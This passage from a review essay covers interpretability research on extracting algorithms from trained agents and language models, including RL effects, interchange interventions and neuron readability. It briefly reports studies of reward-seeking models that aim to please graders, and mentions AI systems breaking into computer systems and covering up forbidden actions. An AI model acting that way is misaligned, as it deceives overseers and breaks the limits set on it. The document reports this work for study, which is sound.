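Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use more information than the policy alone. Their method starts from an agent's action values, its estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. If the estimates are correct, the value of action a in state s for goal g is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

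where the sum is over possible next states s′, r is the reward for reaching s′, and V is its value. Ordinary training looks for values that fit the environment's transition probabilities P. Letcher and colleagues instead keep the agent's values fixed and look for the P that fits them best. Each additional goal gives another equation for the same probabilities.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, if the goal is on square 4, squares 3 and 5 both have the value 1, so you cannot tell from the values which of them an action leads to. You can if you add a second goal on square 7, because for that goal square 3 has the value 0.73 and square 5 has the value 0.9. Letcher and colleagues proved that one goal is enough for almost all reward functions if the environment has finitely many states and no randomness. With random transitions, as many goals as states are enough for almost all reward functions.

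In practice, a few goals were often enough. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The agents' action values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal even at reaching a target velocity, although the original agents had received rewards only for positions.

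They also trained agents on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. One agent had four target positions and another had four target velocities, but the models extracted from them were almost identical. This suggests agents with different goals can learn the same rules. However, the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors. Some of these errors may come from the extraction method rather than the agents.

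Neither method can discover a habit like going to the corner, because both take the agent's goal as given. A researcher who assumed the mouse was pursuing cheese when it was actually heading for the corner would probably recover the wrong rules.

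## What reinforcement learning changes inside language models

The Sokoban agent started with random weights, so every procedure in it came from training with rewards. A large language model (LLM) has already learnt from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, and can do arithmetic, play common games and write out solutions step by step. A procedure found in the model after reinforcement learning may have been there before, so researchers first have to compare the model before and after that training.

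The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The model makes several attempts at a problem, such as a sum with a known result, and earns 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for the others. A common algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the others score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

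Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly elicits abilities the model already has, while others think enough of it creates new ones.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the changes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on maths problems for 600 steps and saved a copy every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the original.

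Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint would not allow a comparison, because each would number its features arbitrarily. Feature 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. The researchers' method, Fixed-SAE Track, therefore trains a single autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints and then freezes it. Its dictionary has 12,288 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Each feature keeps the same meaning throughout training, and its drift is simply

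Δ = mean activation at the last checkpoint − mean activation at the first.

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift in layer 27 was more than four times the largest in layer 6, so the change was concentrated near the output. The amplified features respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the total amplification happened within the first 50 training steps.

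The dictionary leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, and this method would miss any change in that half. The main drift measurements also come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so they may not capture a procedure that the model carries out while writing.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

To earn the reward, the model had to put the correct number inside an answer tag or a box. Du and colleagues therefore measured both strict accuracy, which requires the correct number inside a tag or box, and lenient accuracy, which requires only the correct number.

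| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Share of answers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Trained | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| Trained for 2,000 further steps | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.983 |

Training more than tripled strict accuracy but raised lenient accuracy by only 0.033. On one problem, the original model correctly calculated the answer, 7, but got no credit because it left out the tag. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tag.

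The researchers then steered the original model by adding the directions of the amplified features to its activations in layer 27. This raised strict accuracy from 0.050 to 0.192, slightly above the trained model's 0.175, though the difference is well within the margins of error. The steered result is the best of four steering strengths, and at twice this strength accuracy fell to zero. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovered around 80% of the gain, but by these figures it recovered all of it. Most of what the model gained in this short run was therefore environment-specific scaffolding, which helped the grader find answers that the model could already produce.

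Longer training had a larger effect. Progress had levelled off because the learning rate was shrinking, so the researchers restarted training with a constant rate for 2,000 steps, and lenient accuracy reached 0.408. The paper labels the starting value, 0.300, as the original model's, although the text describes a restart from the later plateau. Either way, accuracy rose by about 0.1, which formatting can't explain.

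Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered lenient accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008. Yet adding the arithmetic features to the original model raised its accuracy by only 0.06, compared with a gain of about 0.34 from training. These features stay active as the trained model writes but fade in the original. Training may have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start, but nobody has worked out this computation from the weights.

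One heavily trained model's responses to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, leaving only an answer in a tag, while its reward stayed high. Because the reward required correct answers, the model had presumably memorised many of them. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems.

### What a model learns from Tic-Tac-Toe

Formatting can't explain every early gain either. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to find the best move in Tic-Tac-Toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable boards, so a program can compute the best moves for each one.

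The models earned part of their reward for using a fixed answer template. As a control, the researchers forced untrained models to use the same template. They found a best move on 0.4% to 8.0% of boards, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained models. Without this control, the researchers could not have ruled out that the improvement came from learning the answer format, as the early jump in strict accuracy did in Du and colleagues' experiment.

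However, the control doesn't rule out that training taught the models other simple things. The models had to name squares with a code, 1 to 9 for X and 10 to 18 for O, and the largest untrained model named a legal move on only 11.7% of boards. It lost 121 of 160 full games by making illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained model lost none that way. A player who picks legal moves at random would do much better than the untrained models. On boards with at least five legal moves, such a player finds a best move 39.2% of the time, and the trained model does so 63.6% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning the code and the rules, and the rest from choosing better among legal moves.

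This skill depends on how the prompt presents the board. The best model's accuracy was 73% when the prompt described each row in words, but 44% when it drew the board in characters. The appendix gives different figures, 75.6% and 50.3%. Replacing X and O with other symbols lowered accuracy less, from 75.6% to 70.1%.

Nagar and Tan also compared the model's moves on boards that are rotations or mirror images of each other. The moves corresponded in only 56.7% of pairs from training and 57.7% of new pairs. Agreement was still only about 60% on pairs where each board has a single best move, though a perfect player's moves would always correspond on these. The model's answers within a pair are still related. It finds the best move on about 62% of such boards, so if its answers were independent, both would be right in only about 39% of pairs.

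Probes showed little change in what the model represents. Their scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Probes for whose turn it is and for the stage of the game scored 1 both before and after training. Probes for the strategic situation, such as whether the player must block or can force a win with a fork (two threats at once), scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after. A test of whether symmetrical boards have similar activations scored 0.70 both times.

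The researchers conclude that training changed how prominent these features are. On a two-dimensional map of a middle layer's activations, the boards became more clearly separated by the stage of the game and less clearly by whose turn it was. A check on the raw activations confirmed only the second change. Along the main axis of variation, the share due to whose turn it was fell from 0.151 to 0.062, while the share due to the stage of the game stayed near 0.20.

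Activation patching showed that the model's move depends on later layers. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves. When they copied the activations in layer 25 of 28 from the first board to the second, the model played the first board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Copying activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, and patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect.

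These results are only weak evidence that the model doesn't look ahead, because the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its reasoning. They would not detect a fork that the model works out in writing. In one example, the model wrote that a move would force the opponent to block and then lead to a win. The move was optimal, although the model had described the board incorrectly.

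### Choosing among learned strategies

Neither Du and colleagues nor Nagar and Tan could control which procedures their models had learnt from text. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came closer to this control by teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. It has only 11 numbers, with scrambled names, and counting returns to 0 after 10.

In an evaluation problem, the model might start with 7, add 3 and multiply by 4, which gives 40, or 7 modulo 11. In an inversion problem, it gets the steps and the result and has to find the starting number. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order and suits evaluation, while backward reasoning undoes them from last to first and suits inversion. To work backward in this example, the model multiplies the result, 7, by 3, which undoes the multiplication by 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, or 1 modulo 11. This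 gives 21, or 10 modulo 11, and subtracting 3 gives the starting number, 7. Either strategy can solve both types of problem, but the less suitable one has to carry an unknown through the calculation.

The researchers first trained models on worked solutions with two to five steps, using only forward solutions for some models, only backward solutions for others, and a random mixture for the rest. They then used GRPO to reward correct answers on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows accuracy on these longer problems.

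| Solutions taught | Evaluation, before rewards | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before rewards | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The models that had learned one strategy never discovered the other. The model that knew both learned within about 40 training steps to match each strategy to the right type of problem, which the researchers call strategy selection. Strategy improvement, which means executing a known strategy more reliably, took longer and required harder problems. When the rewards came from problems with two to five steps, the models with one strategy got slightly worse at the longer ones.

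Selection can make training appear to have strengthened a particular way of reasoning. When 90% of the reward problems were evaluation problems, about 90% of the solutions used forward reasoning. Similarly, a model that backtracks more often after training may have learnt that backtracking suits the training problems, rather than how to backtrack.

The preparation may partly explain why the models did not discover a second strategy. The models went through the same 2,048 worked solutions up to 20 times, which could have suppressed other approaches that the original model knew. The reward training was also short, at most 1,000 steps.

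### Whether rewards elicit or create ability

To test whether rewards had created new ability, Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that a maths version of Qwen answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once and succeeded on 23.5% of attempts on average. Training had made solutions the model could already produce more likely, at least on these fairly easy problems.

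Another comparison used worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. On GSM8K, the examples raised accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly all of the gain from training, which reached 76.0%. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which reached 61.4%.

Both Du and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite research on each side of the dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found that prolonged training can extend that range. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategies in their own experiments, but they accept that new abilities seem to emerge from continued training on difficult problems, and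 consider how this happens an important open question.

There is a similar disagreement about whether rewards can teach a model to combine skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that they could when the model already had the separate skills. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' later experiments, rewards taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems only if its worked solutions had included chains of two.

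The two sides also mean different things by a new ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the original model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will complete it 60% of the time. Someone who sampled the original model thousands of times would call this elicitation, because the model could already do every step, but for a user who asks once, the ability is new. Sampling can't show whether the trained model reaches its answers by a different procedure, which someone trying to extract an algorithm needs to know.

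### From small models to frontier systems

All these experiments used small models and short training runs. Each of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reward runs took two to three hours on one to four graphics processors. AI companies train their most capable models, called frontier systems, for much longer and on more varied tasks. That training probably also selects among strategies the model already has, since a method like GRPO can only reinforce what a model produces, whatever its size. But a larger model starts with more strategies, and longer training gives it more chances to find useful combinations. The small models' failure to invent a strategy is therefore poor evidence about what frontier systems can learn.

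It is harder to predict how much formatting matters in larger models. Du and colleagues found that training amplified similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of whether the features cause behaviour were inconclusive at those sizes. A study of agents that search for information suggests that formatting may not matter less in larger models, even though they follow instructions better.

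*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divided the agents' work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing search queries, and extracting the final answer. A trained model and its original version worked on each question together, with the roles split between them. There are 16 ways to split four roles between two models. Selvendran used the scores to calculate each role's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the trained model could take over the roles.

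Training raised scores by up to 32 points, and query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the gain. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from answer extraction and less from reasoning. Smaller base models gained more from reasoning and search decisions that worked together. The models came from two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, in only two sizes, so the trend can't be extrapolated to frontier systems.

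### Maps and short plans in a language-model agent

Researchers have also recovered information from a larger language model acting as an agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal in grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. The prompt showed the whole grid as text.

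Small neural networks used as probes recovered a rough map from the activations, labelling about 70% of squares correctly. On average, they placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they often missed walls. Linear probes did much worse. After the model had written its reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to predict.

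Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the moves fitted the real grid somewhat better than the decoded map, so the map is at best an incomplete description of what guides the agent.

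Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, and 41.5% using activations from before it. For exact five-move sequences, the activations from before the reasoning worked better, with 7.3% predicted correctly. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time, though guessing that the agent keeps going straight would do better. These plans are much shorter than those in the Sokoban agent. Their causal role is also unclear, because patching a single layer did not change the agent's moves.

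The agent tended to walk towards keys even when there was no door to open. In 17% of these trials it picked up the useless key, much like the game agents with goal misgeneralisation. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of its earlier training. They did not compare the model with a version from before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether text or rewards produced the habit, the map or the plans.

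### Which training pressures spread a trait

Rewards can spread a trait that doesn't help to earn them. As a simplified example, suppose 20% of a model's attempts have some trait. These attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50% of the time, and each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their success. The odds of the trait then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after ten rounds it appears in 61% of attempts. It would spread just as fast if it only tended to accompany whatever caused the higher success rate.

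*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the paper on 3 December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper aims to identify which pressures make harmful traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. It reports that the framework held up in tests on several training pipelines and models. The framework describes how often a trait appears, so it could show which traits training makes more common, but not how the network produces them.

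These researchers are concerned about reward-seeking, among other traits. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well instead of about the task. In a mathematical toy model from *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can take over even when it is very rare at first, if the training tasks are diverse enough. This is presumably because it helps on every task, unlike a specialised habit, which helps on only a few.

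Evidence of reward-seeking in one model may not carry over to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that teaches a model what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, then measures which of them it tries to please. They applied it at different stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the reward-seeking effect.

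## Checking that the network really uses the extracted algorithm

Researchers can test an extracted algorithm against a network's outputs and its internals, and these tests differ greatly in what they can show.

### From matching outputs to swapping variables

The weakest test is whether the algorithm predicts the network's outputs, since different procedures can produce the same moves. A probe can provide evidence that the network represents a variable the algorithm needs, such as which square the goal is on, but not evidence that the network uses that variable.

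Ablation shows whether the network needs certain activations, but not what they represent. If the corridor agent fails after a researcher zeroes some activations, those activations may have encoded the goal's square, the agent's square, or just a constant that later layers rely on.

An interchange intervention also tests whether part of the network has the meaning that the algorithm assigns to it. The researcher takes a variable's value from one run and puts it into another, in both the network and the algorithm, then checks whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the network this is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm gives an exact prediction of each swap's effect.

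The idea belongs to Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm explains a network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to a group of neurons and responds to interventions in the same way as that group. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions. A mapping translates the activations of each group of neurons into a value of the matching variable. The mapping is consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same value as translating first and then running the matching part of the algorithm.

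Interchange accuracy measures how often network and algorithm still agree after a swap. Let b be the input of the run that receives the new value, and s the input of the run that supplies it. Over N such pairs, the accuracy is

(1/N) Σ [network(b, with activations from s) = algorithm(b, with the variable's value from s)],

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. There are usually too many pairs to try them all, so researchers test a random sample.

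### A worked swap

Suppose a researcher finds some activations in the corridor agent that seem to influence its direction. These activations might encode the goal's square, or the difference between the goal's square and the agent's. In one run, the agent is on square 5 and the goal is on square 7. In another, the agent is on square 1 and the goal is on square 3. The agent steps right in both. The researcher copies the activations from the second run into the first.

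| What the activations hold | Value before the swap | Value after the swap | Predicted move from square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal's square | 7 | 3 | Left |
| The difference | +2 | +2 | Right |
| Nothing relevant | – | – | Right |

If the agent steps left, the activations hold the goal's square. If it steps right, the researcher needs another swap to tell whether the activations hold the difference or nothing relevant. The new activations could come, for example, from a run with the agent on square 3 and the goal on square 1, where the difference is −2. The agent should then step left if the activations hold the difference, and right if they hold nothing relevant.

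A wrong hypothesis can score well. Suppose the activations hold the goal's square, but the researcher believes they hold the difference and tries every possible pair of runs. After excluding swaps that would put the goal on the agent's own square, 1,512 remain. The network moves as the wrong hypothesis predicts in 1,092 of these, an interchange accuracy of 72%. A score therefore means little until the researcher has compared it with the scores of rival algorithms, and the most informative swaps are those for which the algorithms predict different moves.

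In a real network, the researcher also has to find the right activations. Distributed Alignment Search finds them by gradient descent and allows a variable to be spread over many neurons. But Méloux and colleagues knew of no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

Studies of agents have mostly used looser versions of this test. When Mini and colleagues copied the maze mouse's cheese channels from one maze to another, they counted how often the most likely move changed rather than comparing each move with an algorithm's prediction. The Sokoban intervention scores treat a trial as a success if any of the alternative moves works, whereas interchange accuracy would count every swap. Interchange accuracy for box movement would therefore probably be lower than the 86.3% intervention score.

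### Several algorithms can pass

An algorithm can have perfect interchange accuracy without being the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues showed this with networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learnt XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1.

Some researchers first look for a circuit and then interpret it. They measure a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's. In the XOR network, many circuits had an error of zero, and each could be read as logic gates in several consistent ways. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried two XOR algorithms this way, and each reached an interchange accuracy of 1 in several places in the network.

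For example, suppose a network outputs whether the number of 1s among three bits a, b and c is odd, which is a ⊕ b ⊕ c, where ⊕ means XOR. One algorithm computes x = a ⊕ b and then x ⊕ c. Another computes y = b ⊕ c and then a ⊕ y. Suppose the network computes both x and y, and outputs x ⊕ y ⊕ b.

Since y ⊕ b = c, the output equals x ⊕ c, so replacing x with a value from another run has exactly the effect that the algorithm with x predicts. Likewise, x ⊕ b = a, so replacing y has exactly the effect that the algorithm with y predicts. Both algorithms get a perfect score, although each leaves out half of what the network does. Only a description that contains both variables predicts the effect of replacing x and y together.

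Published research contains a similar conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two analyses of the same algorithmic task that both seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. To choose between such explanations, they recommend giving most weight to simplicity, to success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and to being "hard to vary". An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

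log P(data | explanation) − complexity.

For example, if both terms are in bits and an explanation gives the agent's actual move a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 occasions, the first term is −15.2. Adding an exception that raises the probability to 0.95 improves this to −7.4, a gain of 7.8 bits. The exception is worth adding if it takes 5 bits to write down, but not if it takes 20. This rule penalises explanations patched to fit the data, but it can't resolve every conflict. The two algorithms for three bits tie because they are equally long and predict the output equally well.

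Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Any algorithm that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough if that is all they want to do. Uniqueness matters more for claims about what a network is doing, such as whether an agent plans, because one algorithm that passes the checks may involve planning while another does not.

### Different circuits with the same function

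Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder form of the problem in pretrained language models. They asked whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In their task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to predict D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training text, and added a mixed control set. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted all 75 circuits by removing connections that have little effect on the output.

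The bands seem to share a mechanism, even though their circuits contained different connections and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands confirmed that the internal representations were interchangeable. Even repeated extractions from the same band produced different circuits, so the method seems to pick one of many equivalent sets of connections.

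This result would mean little if the method couldn't detect real differences, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same procedure found the difference. However, the main result comes from a simple copying task, with a smaller replication on grammar. The method could also miss differences between token positions or inside a component.

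Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, including those that the extraction method removed. If a component has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit uses one, the test keeps all 50. Keeping every connection raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

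### When two ablations disagree

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) showed that the choice of ablation can reverse a conclusion. Yavuz asked a small language model two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that had a large effect when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The individual neurons' effects added up neatly, and the same neurons mattered for rephrased and new questions. These results look like good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

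Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the model's preference hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a median size of 2.53 and a median deviation of 0.12. Zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, with no sign of removing information about a particular city. Yavuz could not have learned this from the comparison with random neurons.

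In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as naming the enemy of the hero of *The Lion King*. The first step is to find the hero, Simba, and the second is to find his enemy, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the hero made the model rank "Simba" above "Scar". This happened in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, and never with random neurons. Part of the effect was just disruption, because copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably.

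A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened more often when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Finding a group of neurons that changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the network depends on that group.

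These results also affect the evidence on reward learning. Demircan and colleagues found that Llama played worse after they zeroed a feature resembling a TD error. Replacing the feature's value with one from another moment in the game would be a better test of whether the model uses it as an error signal. Taufeeque and colleagues also zeroed the Sokoban agent's memory, but their account is also supported by their ability to redirect boxes by editing the agent's plan.

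### How much a full explanation must cover

An interchange test checks the variables that a researcher has described, but it doesn't measure how much of the network the description leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has published test cases for complete explanations. They are recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks (Hilton, 2026, *AlgZoo*). As of January 2026, the largest one that ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

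That network reads ten numbers one by one and reports the position of the second-largest. In the shorter sequence 3, 9, 5, 7, the right answer would be position 4. The network has a single recurrent layer with 16 hidden neurons. It has 16 weights from the input to the hidden neurons, 16 × 16 = 256 between the hidden neurons, and 10 × 16 = 160 from the hidden neurons to the outputs, for a total of 432.

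ARC failed partly because its standard is very demanding. In its view, explaining a trained network means calculating the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. If a network chooses among 10 positions, assuming that it guesses at random gives an estimate of 10%, but this is a poor estimate. A better one would be derived from what the weights do.

One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95% of the time, running it on 1,000 random sequences gives an estimate of its accuracy that is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. An estimate based on an explanation would have to be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation. Hilton writes that achieving this for the 432-parameter network would be a major research breakthrough.

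The other way, called surprise accounting, defines what it means to fully understand a network. If a network picks the right one of 10 positions in all 100 tests, someone who thought it was guessing should be surprised by about 332 bits, because the chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A good explanation makes the result expected, but any unlikely coincidence among the weights that the explanation relies on also counts as surprise. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total remaining surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

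Published accounts of trained agents meet a much looser standard than ARC's. The Sokoban network has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the one on which ARC failed to meet its own standard, yet researchers have described its main steps and confirmed many of them with interventions. They could do this because they had an easier task, which didn't include calculating the network's solve rate from its weights. But ARC's standard is less demanding in one respect, because it doesn't require a procedure that a person can read. A calculation that predicts a network's accuracy very well might therefore satisfy ARC without being an extracted algorithm.

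### Full understanding or useful results

Hilton thinks researchers who aim for full understanding have spent too much effort partly explaining huge models and too little completely explaining slightly complex ones. If researchers are ever to understand a language model with billions of parameters, they should probably first find it easy to explain a model with a few hundred.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It cites steady progress towards circuits that are both simpler and more faithful, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a network is really doing. The chess network partly supports this, because researchers had to look inside it to learn that it had found winning moves and then rejected them.

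*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the statement from Nanda's team, instead judges a method by how much it helps with measurable tasks that stand in for AI safety problems. The statement recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and inventing new ones only when these fail. It also allows curiosity-driven research, provided the work has a time limit and is checked against a practical task at the end. By this standard, extracting an algorithm is often unnecessary. For example, Langosco and colleagues exposed the CoinRun agent's habit just by moving the coin.

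A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. That is true, but these successes were picked with hindsight, so they don't show how often research without a practical target turns out to be useful. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh raises a more specific concern. Tools that put a model's activations into words can describe thoughts the model never had, and a team that doesn't understand the mechanism may not notice.

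Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Another is that AI systems have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. These reasons concern the urgency of the work, not whether full understanding is possible.

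### Can single neurons be read?

Fully understanding a network would be more realistic if its own parts were readable. A transformer has layers of neurons between its attention layers, and each neuron computes one number per token. Many researchers came to believe that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. This idea, called superposition, is a major reason for using sparse autoencoders.

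*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this belief rests on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the best-known example of superposition, in an image network from the 2010s. Almost no neuron in that network's last layer was easy to interpret. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata gives a preliminary estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

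According to Cammarata, a neuron's history often explains why it seems to respond to a mixture of things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But deciding that these are one job takes judgement, and Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on that judgement and on how many weak activations one counts.

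A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a model that sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, from which another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was easy because the alternatives were random texts, which seldom concern the neuron's topic.

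Other groups reached similar conclusions. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

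Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested whether single neurons are useful in practice. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

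Superposition may still exist elsewhere in these models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. This list has to carry far more information than its length comfortably allows, but mixing concepts in the neurons as well would create too much interference.

The sceptics mostly question how far the results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to hold the rise in error to 2.9% for each model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, a list of 286,000 for one token is far too long to serve as an extracted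 algorithm. Someone would still have to find a simpler procedure that explains how the neurons work together, as Taufeeque and colleagues did after labelling the Sokoban network's channels.

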